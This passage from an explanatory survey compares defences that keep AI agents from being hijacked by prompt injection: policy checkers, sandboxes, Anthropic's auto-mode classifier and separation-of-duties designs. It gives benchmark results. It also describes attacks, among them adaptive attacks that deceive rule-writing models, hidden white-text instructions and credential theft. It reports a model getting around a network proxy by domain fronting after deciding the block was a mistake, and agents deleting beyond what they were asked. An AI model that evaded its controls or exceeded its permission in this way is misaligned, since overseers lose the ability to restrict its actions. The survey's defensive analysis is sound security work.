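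One Progent policy can also cover several agents. Shi and colleagues built a system with a coordinator and six specialists and placed a single check between the group and its tools. The check stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. It ignores the messages between agents and inspects only the resulting tool calls, so unlike multi-CaMeL, it doesn't have to separate instructions from data in those messages. This works when all the agents serve the same user and the owner controls all their tools.

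FIDES stopped every attack in its AgentDojo test, after Costa and colleagues excluded three cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The same attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times when FIDES hid data but enforced no rules. However, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which no real owner could know in advance. The result is good evidence that the rules work when the labels are right, but it does not show whether an owner would label the fields correctly.

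Success on ordinary tasks fell substantially. The table shows task success without an attack, with GPT-4o in the first three columns and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in the last. The averages weight each suite equally.

| Suite | No rules | Rules, nothing hidden | FIDES with rules | FIDES with rules, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
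| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Hiding data recovers some of the performance lost to the rules, and a better planner recovers more. Costa and colleagues describe the overall loss as "modest" and report that FIDES with o1 came within 6.3 percentage points of an ordinary agent, but they measured that gap with the rules switched off. With the rules on, o1 lost about 23 points. Many of the failed banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules block by design.

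### When the attacker knows the defence

These results all come from attacks that predate the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve defences, mostly model-level or filtering ones, with success rates above 90% against most of them. A rule on account numbers should be harder to break, because no wording can change X-900 into C-218. But a model writes Progent's rules and reads untrusted data whenever it updates them, so an attacker can target that model.

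Shi and colleagues tested attacks that try to get the policy expanded. One added a reminder to update the policy and permit the necessary tools, and another used an automated method to search for effective wording. These attacks raised the success rate only slightly, even with every expansion approved automatically.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. They used the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, so that the model would add it to the policy.

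| Suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Narisetty and colleagues warn that this is one small test of a single hand-written attack on a weak model. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because the milder wording meant to deceive the rule writer also made the agent less likely to obey. Results from the workspace suite don't show whether Progent works, since the attacks there failed even without a defence. The team did not try attacks optimised with access to the model's internals, or attacks that use only tools the policy already allows. They sell agent-security tools built on the same principle, and the work is not peer-reviewed. Progent also reduced task success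 under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

In AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues used stronger automated attacks, which succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the best earlier adaptive attack. Their attack succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent. Progent held up much better than DataFilter, a filtering defence, against which the same method raised the success rate from 5.7% to 33.4%. However, a 7.7% success rate is still a serious risk for an agent that makes payments.

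Aljumaily (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, separates what a deceived model attempts from what a fixed check lets through. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's call in 84% of attack episodes, and the check admitted 7.7%. For a smaller version of the model, the figures were 64% and 1.3%. Most of the protection therefore came from the check. These attacks were also fixed. Aljumaily examined adaptive attacks only in a simulation, which assumed that guardrails in the model wear down under repeated attempts, so the sim­ulated failure of those guardrails is not independent evidence that they fail.

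### Ten transfers of $900

A rule that looks at one call at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. Suppose the shop caps every transfer at $1,000. An attacker who gets the agent to make ten transfers of $900 takes $9,000 without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the check has to remember earlier transfers:

```
allow send_money
    when paid_today + amount <= 1000
```

The payment total has to be stored where the agent cannot change it, and it has to include payments by every agent that uses the account. Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call. The model that updates Progent's rules could lower the cap after each payment, and the change would take effect immediately because it narrows what the agent may do. But the limit would then depend on the model subtracting every payment, and Progent skips updates after actions that bring in no new information,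 such as sending an email. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could easily keep a record of past actions and check rules against it, but they tested only rules about the current call.

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed a general limit on what such checks can enforce. A monitor that watches a program's steps and can only stop it before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that are broken at a definite step and stay broken whatever happens later. The $1,000 daily limit is a safety property because it is broken by the transfer that takes the total above $1,000. "No refund before the parcel has arrived" is another. A monitor with enough memory can enforce both.

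By contrast, the monitor could never detect a violation of the rule "every customer who returns a parcel eventually gets a refund", because the refund might still come however long the customer has waited. Rules that something must eventually happen are called liveness properties. The shop could make violations detectable by adding a 14-day deadline, but stopping the agent on day 14 would still leave the customer without a refund.

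CaMeLoT can handle some of these rules because it checks CaMeL's whole plan in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every step between those points. The software marks each point with the tools called so far and the provenance of the values in use. A model checker, a program that searches all paths through such a map, then tests rules written in temporal logic. In a company's security team, one such rule might be:

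```
Always( open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually( closed(ticket) ) )
```

Under this rule, once the agent opens an incident ticket, every continuation of the plan must eventually close it. A monitor that only watches the agent work could not enforce this, but CaMeLoT can because its check rejects any plan that lacks the closing step.

Like CaMeL, the method doesn't suit an agent that decides each step as it goes. It also simplifies loops by assuming they may repeat any number of times. This keeps the map finite and avoids missing violations, but it can reject safe plans. CaMeL still checks the rules that depend on actual values at run time. For example, if the agent reads the ten amounts from a file, only a running total can enforce the $1,000 limit.

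### Holding an action until more is known

Sometimes a rule cannot determine whether an action is harmful until later steps show its purpose. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent setting up a software project from an online guide. One step is to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so blocking them all would disrupt ordinary work. But this script steals a private key when it runs, and a monitor that must allow or block the installation immediately has no evidence of the theft.

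Their system, Kairos, can also defer the decision. It works at the edge of the agent's virtual machine, where it monitors file and network operations instead of named tools. When its fixed policy cannot settle a case, Kairos writes the file to a copy visible only to the agent and lets the agent continue. In the example, the agent then saves its code, the script runs and tries to send out the key, and the fixed policy blocks it. Based on this evidence, a reviewer discards the script before it reaches the real project.

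Kairos can also hold requests that make external changes, such as payments, while giving the agent a stand-in reply. It cannot hold a request for information that the agent needs to continue, so the reviewer must decide on that request before it goes out. The current prototype would not judge all ten transfers together, because each new transfer forces a decision on those already waiting, but the reviewer would see the earlier transfers in the record.

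The reviewer is a language model by default, though a person could do the job. The model reads untrusted text as evidence, so an attacker can try to persuade it. The reviewer decides only the cases that the fixed policy defers, and it can never override a refusal.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without an attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% undefended. Replacing the reviewer with automatic refusal of every deferred action left attack success about the same but reduced task success to 42.7%. A fixed policy would thus have been about as safe without the reviewer, which mainly let the agent complete more tasks. The benchmark simulates its tools in memory, so these runs tested the rules and the reviewer through an adapter, but not the virtual machine.

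Kairos did worse on harder tests. On AgentDyn, the benchmark whose tasks require replanning, it completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with a published 55.5% for an undefended agent. It completed fewer because later steps often depended on an action it was holding. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, mostly when a request told the agent to follow a document and the reviewer treated the attacker's text in that document as authorised.

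### A permitted payment for a false reason

Suppose the real customer behind order 4471 keeps the goods but writes that the parcel is on its way back. The agent sends a single $60 payment to C-218. Progent's rule allows the payment because the account and the amount match. FIDES allows it if its rules let the planner act on an untrusted "yes" to the question "does the customer report a return?" The daily total is far below the cap. Kairos would release the payment without consulting its reviewer, because the account and the amount both come from the shop's own records.

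Shi and colleagues exclude attacks of this kind, in which the attacker needs only the permissions that the task requires. They argue that someone who controls the agent's source of information can falsify it, and that a person could not tell the difference either. That is true of a reviewer who sees only the customer's email, but the shop may have better evidence, such as the courier's scan of the returned parcel. If the shop requires a scan before any refund, fixed code can check that the customer sent a parcel back, though not that the item was inside.

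## Anthropic's sandboxes: limits on what an agent can reach

Progent's rules can compare a payment's account number with the right one because the payment arrives as named fields. Such rules have much less to check when a coding agent works through a shell. A single command can start a program the agent wrote a minute earlier, and inspecting the command may not reveal what that program will do. But the operating system can limit what any program reaches.

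Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains how the company applies such limits to three products. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which it calls the blast radius. It says better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the blast radius grows as agents gain abilities and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but its developers now grant that access routinely.

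Limits on an agent's environment reduce the damage from harmful user requests, a model that does something nobody requested, and outside attackers. If a password never enters the agent's environment, none of them can get it out. Anthropic therefore designs the environment first and treats training, system prompts and classifiers as an additional defence.

Anthropic's report covers its own products and contains no independent measurement of how well the limits hold. In a short blog post with the same title, *How we contain Claude across products*, Willison (2026) praised the report's detail because vendors rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them, but he did not test the products.

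### Three products and their users

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, an established isolation tool, to separate the code from the rest of the machine. Claude can run programs and create files there, but it cannot reach the user's computer. The user needs no technical knowledge because Claude never asks for approval. The drawback is that Claude cannot open the user's own files, and its workspace is deleted after the session. Like any hosting company, Anthropic must still protect its servers and keep customers isolated from one another.

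Claude Code, the programming agent, runs on the developer's machine because it needs the project's files and the shell. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic considered this workable because the typical user is a developer who understands shell commands, including those that delete files.

The company later added a sandbox, in which the operating system enforces the limits. Commands can read files, but they can write only inside the project folder, and the network is off by default. Within those limits, the agent mostly works without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, explains why both file and network limits are needed. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out any secret it managed to read, and one with unrestricted file access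 could alter the system, escape the sandbox and regain network access.

The user has to turn this sandbox on. According to Anthropic's documentation, it covers shell commands, while other tools still depend on permission settings, and it does not run natively on Windows.

Claude Cowork does general office work, so its typical user can't read shell commands and couldn't judge whether to approve `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The user chooses a folder that the virtual machine may open, and can make it read-only or forbid deletions. The rest of the real computer is invisible from inside the virtual machine, and the user's credentials stay outside it. A hijacked agent could still ruin the chosen folder.

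In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the limits on each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can get a command run without them. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception to the limits. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't run either, so it couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside, a change it says had minimal security impact.

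Anthropic also moved locally installed connectors, which link Claude to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine because some of them need to reach databases or programs on the computer. The virtual machine therefore does not restrict them. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user chooses to install and lets a company's administrators decide which ones to allow.

### Users who approve almost everything

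Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that, since most requests are probably harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users approved 97% of permission prompts, although the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline consistent with fatigue. Developers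 may be more careful at work, because the testers used an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose.

Many users also remove the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approve every command that starts Python or a similar interpreter, which in practice permits anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

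In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts all concern something outside the sandbox's boundary. Fewer prompts also improve safety if people read the rest more carefully, but the 84% figure measures only the drop in prompts.

### A classifier in place of the approver

Anthropic built auto mode for work that a sandbox would obstruct. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a language model, that decides whether each risky action may go ahead. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision, or the results of tool calls, where an attacker's text would arrive. A separate detector scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if they appear to contain an injection.

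When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This lets work continue after a block, but it also gives a determined agent several attempts to find a phrasing or method that passes.

Auto mode's classifier caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent set out to delete branches on the shared server as well. The 83% comes from only 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed about nine, so it is consistent with a true miss rate between roughly 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user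 had said as consent. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who was already reviewing every action carefully.

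Two outside companies tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Some of the attacks in the second round were new to Anthropic, which makes the improvement more credible. Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which may also have made them easier to resist. Neither company tested whether the sandbox or the virtual machine would withstand an attack.

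### One attempt and a hundred

The Claude models have become much harder to hijack. According to Anthropic's May account, single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. When attackers had 100 attempts, they succeeded in 5 to 6% of cases.

An attacker who can email a refund agent can try as often as they like, so the second figure matters more. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

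```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With p = 0.001 and k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Gray Swan measured somewhat less. Rounding could explain the difference, since a true rate of 0.06% would also appear as 0.1% and would give about 6%. But the formula overestimates in other tests too, sometimes by far more than rounding could explain. The table compares its predictions with results from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and with older figures that The Decoder reported for Opus 4.5. The coding and computer-use results are for models with extended thinking and without extra safeguards.

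| Model and test | Success of one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.7, coding | 2.34% | 200 | 99.1% | 60% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The main reason is that p differs from one situation to another. In the computer-use test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all. About 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The attacker had found one weak spot, and repeated attempts failed in the other 13 scenarios. If the successes had been spread evenly, the attacker would have broken into most of the scenarios.

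The formula can also underestimate, because attackers who learn from each refusal, as one did with Ash, raise p as they go. The May account describes the 100 attempts against Opus 4.7 as adaptive, but according to the Opus 4.8 system card, Gray Swan drew them from an existing pool of attacks that had worked on several models, so nobody had tailored them to Opus 4.7 for this test.

The coding test better represents a determined attacker. Gray Swan used earlier models to train an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Within 200 attempts, it hijacked Opus 4.7 in 60% of the scenarios, or 25% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get to rehearse on the exact system they will attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

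Opus 5, released in July 2026, did better. The trained attacker hijacked it in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, and in 4 with the injection detectors on. Anthropic has retired the older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had almost reached the best possible score. On the replacement, which also uses a fixed set of attacks, 0.2% of single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, as did 2.0% of attackers given 15 attempts. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%.

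Few other developers publish the figures needed to check such comparisons. VentureBeat surveyed what four companies had published by spring 2026 and found results for repeated attempts only from Anthropic. OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google gave no score for injection.

A defense that lets through even 0.2% of attacks is not enough on its own to protect an agent that handles money or passwords and reads mail from anyone. If limits on the environment keep the agent from reaching a file, repeated attempts to make it read that file will all fail.

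### How the boundaries failed

That holds only if the limit is in the right place and in force from the start. Anthropic discloses four cases in which the boundary or the assumptions behind it were flawed.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let an attacker run code before the user had consented. In the simplest, a developer downloads a project to review a proposed change. The project contains a settings file with a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point. Claude Code read this file during startup, before it asked whether the developer trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran before the developer could refuse. The fault was in Anthropic's startup code, and the model could not have prevented it either. This violated Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked, because the command ran before the check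 began. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it processes the project's settings.

The second failure involved a deceived employee. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it, as colleagues often do. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions for Claude to read the file holding the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

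Opus 4.7's 0.1% figure doesn't apply here, because it measures attacks that arrive in tool results. This instruction came from the user, and the model's defences depend on following what the user wants. CaMeL has the same weakness. The person and the model both failed to stop the theft, and Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of reach. The standard sandbox lets commands read files, so prevention would depend mostly on the network limit unless someone also blocks access to the credentials folder.

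After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's own agents read that chat, so staff added a marker string to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

In the third case, the network limit worked as designed. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's own, which Cowork needs to run. An attacker hid instructions in a file, along with a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain.

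PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* documents what appears to be the same attack, two days after Cowork's release in January 2026. The security company hid instructions in a Word document, in white one-point type on a white background. When a user asked Cowork to analyse a folder of property documents using that file, Cowork sent a loan estimate to the attacker without asking for approval. PromptArmor demonstrated this on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and carried out a similar theft with Opus 4.5. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Anthropic's own account omits that history, which is a reason to read it alongside outside reports.

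The fourth failure was a gap in monitoring, and no data leaked. Many companies install security software that monitors every program on an employee's computer for intrusions. This software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the isolation that contains Claude also blocks the software. An attack inside the chosen folder could therefore go unnoticed. Administrators can retrieve logs from Cowork afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

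### An approved address grants everything behind it

After the file theft, Anthropic stopped seeing its list of approved domains as a list of safe destinations and began to see each entry as a grant of capability. Approving a domain lets the agent use every function available there, and Anthropic's domain offers file uploads to any customer's account. Similarly, a refund agent allowed to contact only its email provider could still email anyone.

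The fix narrows this access with a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, which now runs inside the virtual machine. The proxy inspects every request to Anthropic's domain and passes only those that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's request by the time it reaches Anthropic's servers.

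Anthropic had already used a tighter design for the web version of Claude Code. When the agent sends code to GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, a proxy outside the sandbox checks the repository and the branch before attaching the real credentials, which the agent never holds. Like Progent, the proxy applies a rule to arguments, but it does so at the edge of the environment, so the rule also covers programs the agent wrote.

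An agent may also try to get around network limits without any attacker involved. During internal use of Opus 4.8, Anthropic recorded attempts to bypass a proxy that blocked certain websites. These occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs, and some succeeded. In one attempt, the model used domain fronting, which disguises a request to a blocked site as a request to an approved one. It had reasoned that the block was probably a misconfiguration and that fetching public data was legitimate. A list of domain names is a weak boundary against a model that knows such techniques.

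Anthropic also concludes from these failures that developers should distrust components they have built themselves. The virtual machine software, gVisor and the operating system's own filters all held, having already survived years of attacks by capable adversaries. The parts that failed, the startup code and the network proxy, were new. But the proxy enforced its list correctly, and the list itself was wrong. A mature tool would not have supplied a better list, because someone still has to decide which addresses and files the job requires for each new product.

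Such mistakes have also affected outsiders. In 2026, Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. AFP reported that supposedly isolated agents being tested at OpenAI attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Sub-agents and borrowed trust

Putting an agent in a sandbox doesn't make what it reads there trustworthy. A connector that has passed a security audit can still deliver a hostile document. A remote tool can also change after the user has approved it, whereas a user can pin a local tool to one version. Anthropic therefore inspects tool results before the model receives them, even when they come from trusted tools. Inspecting the logs later would help little, because they record a theft by a deceived agent as a successful, authorised request.

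Sub-agents make this harder. An agent can have a sub-agent read a web page and return only a few structured facts, much as CaMeL's quarantined model does. But developers are tempted to trust the sub-agent's answer more than the page itself, because it comes from their own system. Anthropic warns that this creates a new route for injection. If an attacker has hijacked the sub-agent through the page, the attacker's text is trusted more when the sub-agent returns it than it was on the page. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that delegation can break a guarantee even when every agent keeps it individually, and misplaced trust in a sub-agent is one way this can happen in a commercial product.

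Auto mode checks delegated tasks before and after a sub-agent runs. Before the main agent delegates a task, the classifier compares it with the user's request and can refuse it. This check must happen before the handoff because the sub-agent treats the instruction as its user's request. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews all its actions. If it finds something suspicious, it attaches a warning to the results but still delivers them. In Wang's terms, this leaves an enforcement gap on the return path, since the main agent has to act on the warning. The gap applies only to the sub-agent's report, because its individual actions pass through the blocking classifier.

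An injection can also outlast the session in which it arrived. Agents increasingly keep memory files, project notes and the state of scheduled jobs, and reload them at the start of every session. If an attacker gets text into one of these, the agent reads it again each time as part of its own notes. Anthropic expects that classifiers will have to scan this material whenever a session begins. The temporary container on Anthropic's servers avoids the problem for files by deleting them, but this also prevents Claude from continuing work there from an earlier session.

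## Models that propose actions and fixed code that executes them

Anthropic's virtual machine confines a hijacked agent to the folder the user chose, but it can't separate wanted deletions from malicious ones inside that folder. Each action therefore needs its own check. Accountants have long handled a similar problem through separation of duties, which bars anyone from both proposing and approving a sensitive transaction. Three designs from 2026 apply this idea to agents by having a model propose actions and fixed code execute them.

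### One deletion, from request to audit

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), independent researcher Jing puts four roles between an agent and the operating system. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate checks it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor later reviews the records. Jing assumes that an attacker may fully control what the agent submits.

Suppose the refund shop's agent has written a script to delete last year's exported customer lists. The planner submits the request in a fixed form that names the operation and the folder's full path, so the gate can compare these fields with its rules without interpreting a shell command. The gate also accepts ordinary commands, which are harder to check. For each request, it returns ALLOW, ASK or DENY. Here it returns ASK, so an employee has to approve the deletion, and the request fails if nobody replies in time.

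The gate also computes a digest of the script, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and ties the approval to that digest. Before running the script, the executor computes the digest again and confirms that the approval is unused. It marks the approval as used and runs the script inside a sandbox. Each step adds a line to a ledger that the agent cannot edit. The auditor reads this ledger on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

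A hijacked agent could wait for approval and then swap in a script that deletes the current customer records. The new script would have a different digest, so the executor would refuse it. The agent could not reuse the approval next week either. Jing added both protections only after tests showed they were needed. An early version checked the request's description but not the script, and two of seven altered scripts deleted a decoy file. Another version allowed agents to reuse approvals.

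The whole system has 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules, far less than the 200,000 or more instructions that Anderson considered impossible to verify. Testing still found four defects, none of which design review had caught. One was a programming error that made the gate crash on two kinds of request. The system treated each crash as a denial, so the error made it seem stricter rather than broken.

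### Attacks, refusals and delay

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases. The largest group is 122 bypass attempts, which disguise a forbidden operation so that the rules won't detect it. Five of these could never have run, so the attack success rates below cover the other 117. Jing counted every ASK as approved, cautiously assuming that a hijacked agent would approve its own request.

| Configuration | Bypass attempts that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
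|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with the executor checking the script's digest | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The digest check made no difference to bypass attempts, but it raised the share of blocked attacks on approvals from 61.3% to 90.3%. Jing acknowledges that the last large improvement came from the sandbox. The full system had a "false allow" rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations in the benchmark.

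The 7.7% is a prediction from a simplified software model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and 5 of those (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, since the model had also predicted five successes, but none of them matched the real ones. One of the real successes deleted a file outside the agent's workspace, because the sandbox restricted deletions only on the disk volume that held the workspace. With the sandbox off, another 45 of 88 attacks ran. In a first attempt at that test, two attacks reached the live system through a network share and deleted a protected file, which Jing had to restore.

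The false refusals happened because the gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox blocked, so some tasks failed after the gate approved them. An owner could avoid many of these refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundary.

A check took 4 to 6 milliseconds with an empty ledger, but the ledger grows with every action, and the gate has to search it for earlier approvals. At 50,000 entries, which a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach in a month or two, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Searching backwards from the newest entry cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. An attacker could still slow the gate down by repeatedly sending requests that cite very old approvals.

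Two runs of about 24 hours confirmed that delay grew with the ledger, by 50 milliseconds per 10,000 entries before the repair and 25 after it. Some of this growth came from the test software, which was also reading the whole ledger. After this was corrected, a six-hour run showed an increase of 4.6 milliseconds. A worse problem was that the ledger lost records when several processes wrote to it at once. It lost 9.7% with two writers and 31.3% with eight, so an auditor would have reviewed an incomplete history. Locking the file during each write stopped the losses but made writing about 4.5 times slower.

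### What fixed rules miss and what models miss

Jing also tested whether a model could do the gate's job. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were told to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 cases five times. Based on the majority of the five answers for each case, Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 bypass attempts, DeepSeek 56, and Astra all 59.

These figures may make the models look worse than they are, because the scoring also counts a request for approval as a yes, even though the models had been told to ask. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would have scored the same as one that ran everything. Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls, so its 59 failures may include many cases where it was right to ask. The gate was scored the same way, but its rules deny many operations outright. The experiment is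 therefore better evidence that models rarely refuse than that they fail to recognise danger.

Jing concludes from these results that fixed rules and models have "non-overlapping blind spots". Fixed rules miss unfamiliar ways of writing the same thing. Windows, for example, can give a folder a second, shorter name, so that `C:\PROGRA~1` usually means `C:\Program Files`. A rule that compares text may protect the long name and miss the short one, while a model that has learned the convention can recognize both as the same folder. The fixed request form doesn't remove the problem, because the short name is also a valid full path. In a version that accepted only requests in this form, 4 of 18 bypass attempts succeeded.

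Models are vulnerable to wording that sounds like permission. Astra took the bare phrase "please execute this" as authorisation, but the phrase has no effect on a rule that compares an operation and a path. Models are also inconsistent, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Across five runs of each case, they gave the same answer every time in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

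The two weaknesses are different, but they appear to overlap. Without the sandbox, Jing's design missed 30.8% of bypass attempts, which would be about 18 in a sample of 59. Opus 5, the most cautious of the models, stopped only 6 of 59. Even if the rules had missed all six of those, about 12 attempts would have passed both checks. Counting requests for approval as catches might shrink the overlap, if someone competent answered them.

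The sandbox handled many of the commands that the rules missed, without using a model. Commands with short names or unusual slashes, and Python programs that delete files, must all go through the operating system, which works out which file they refer to before it acts. A check at that point does not depend on how the agent wrote the command. When fixed code misses a disguised command, moving the check closer to the file may work better than adding a model to interpret the command.

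A model could contribute more where the harm depends on the purpose of an action. Three of the five attacks that took effect in the real sandbox deleted files inside the workspace, where the agent was allowed to delete. Such a deletion could be sabotage or tidying, depending on what the owner asked for, which can't be determined from the path or the operation.

Jing nevertheless limits the auditor to review, with no say in whether an action runs. The test results support this choice, because a model with authority to approve actions would bring its inconsistency and its susceptibility to official-sounding language into the final decision. Jing also cites a warning in an industry analysis that agents can defeat separation of duties by routing approvals through one another. The drawback of limiting the auditor to review is that it finds a malicious deletion only after it has happened, so its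 report is another warning that cannot block the action.

Jing recommends that future systems use a model for questions of context and fixed code for the final decision on anything a rule can specify. Jing did not build or evaluate such a system. It could catch more attacks, but it could also add the model's false refusals to those of the sandbox.

### A rejected report during an attack

In Jing's system, refusing an operation is usually safe, because an operation that doesn't run cannot delete anything. But refusal is usually unsafe for an agent that defends a network, because doing nothing leaves the attacker free to continue. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested such agents in a system where their proposed actions had to pass a fixed check.

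Each agent investigates one kind of intrusion by searching network and system logs, but it cannot change anything itself. To block a connection, it must finish with a report in a set format that names the target and confirms that an attack is under way. A manifest file lists the fields the report must contain and the actions the agent may request. Ordinary code checks the report against the manifest and, if it passes, applies the block.

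The researchers ran 18 trials of an attack modelled on the ransomware group DarkSide, using a small simulated company network. One agent looked for command-and-control traffic, through which an attacker directs infected machines, and the other looked for data theft. In 13 trials, the code accepted an agent's report and blocked the attacker, which kept the infection to one machine and prevented any theft. The blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the agent started work.

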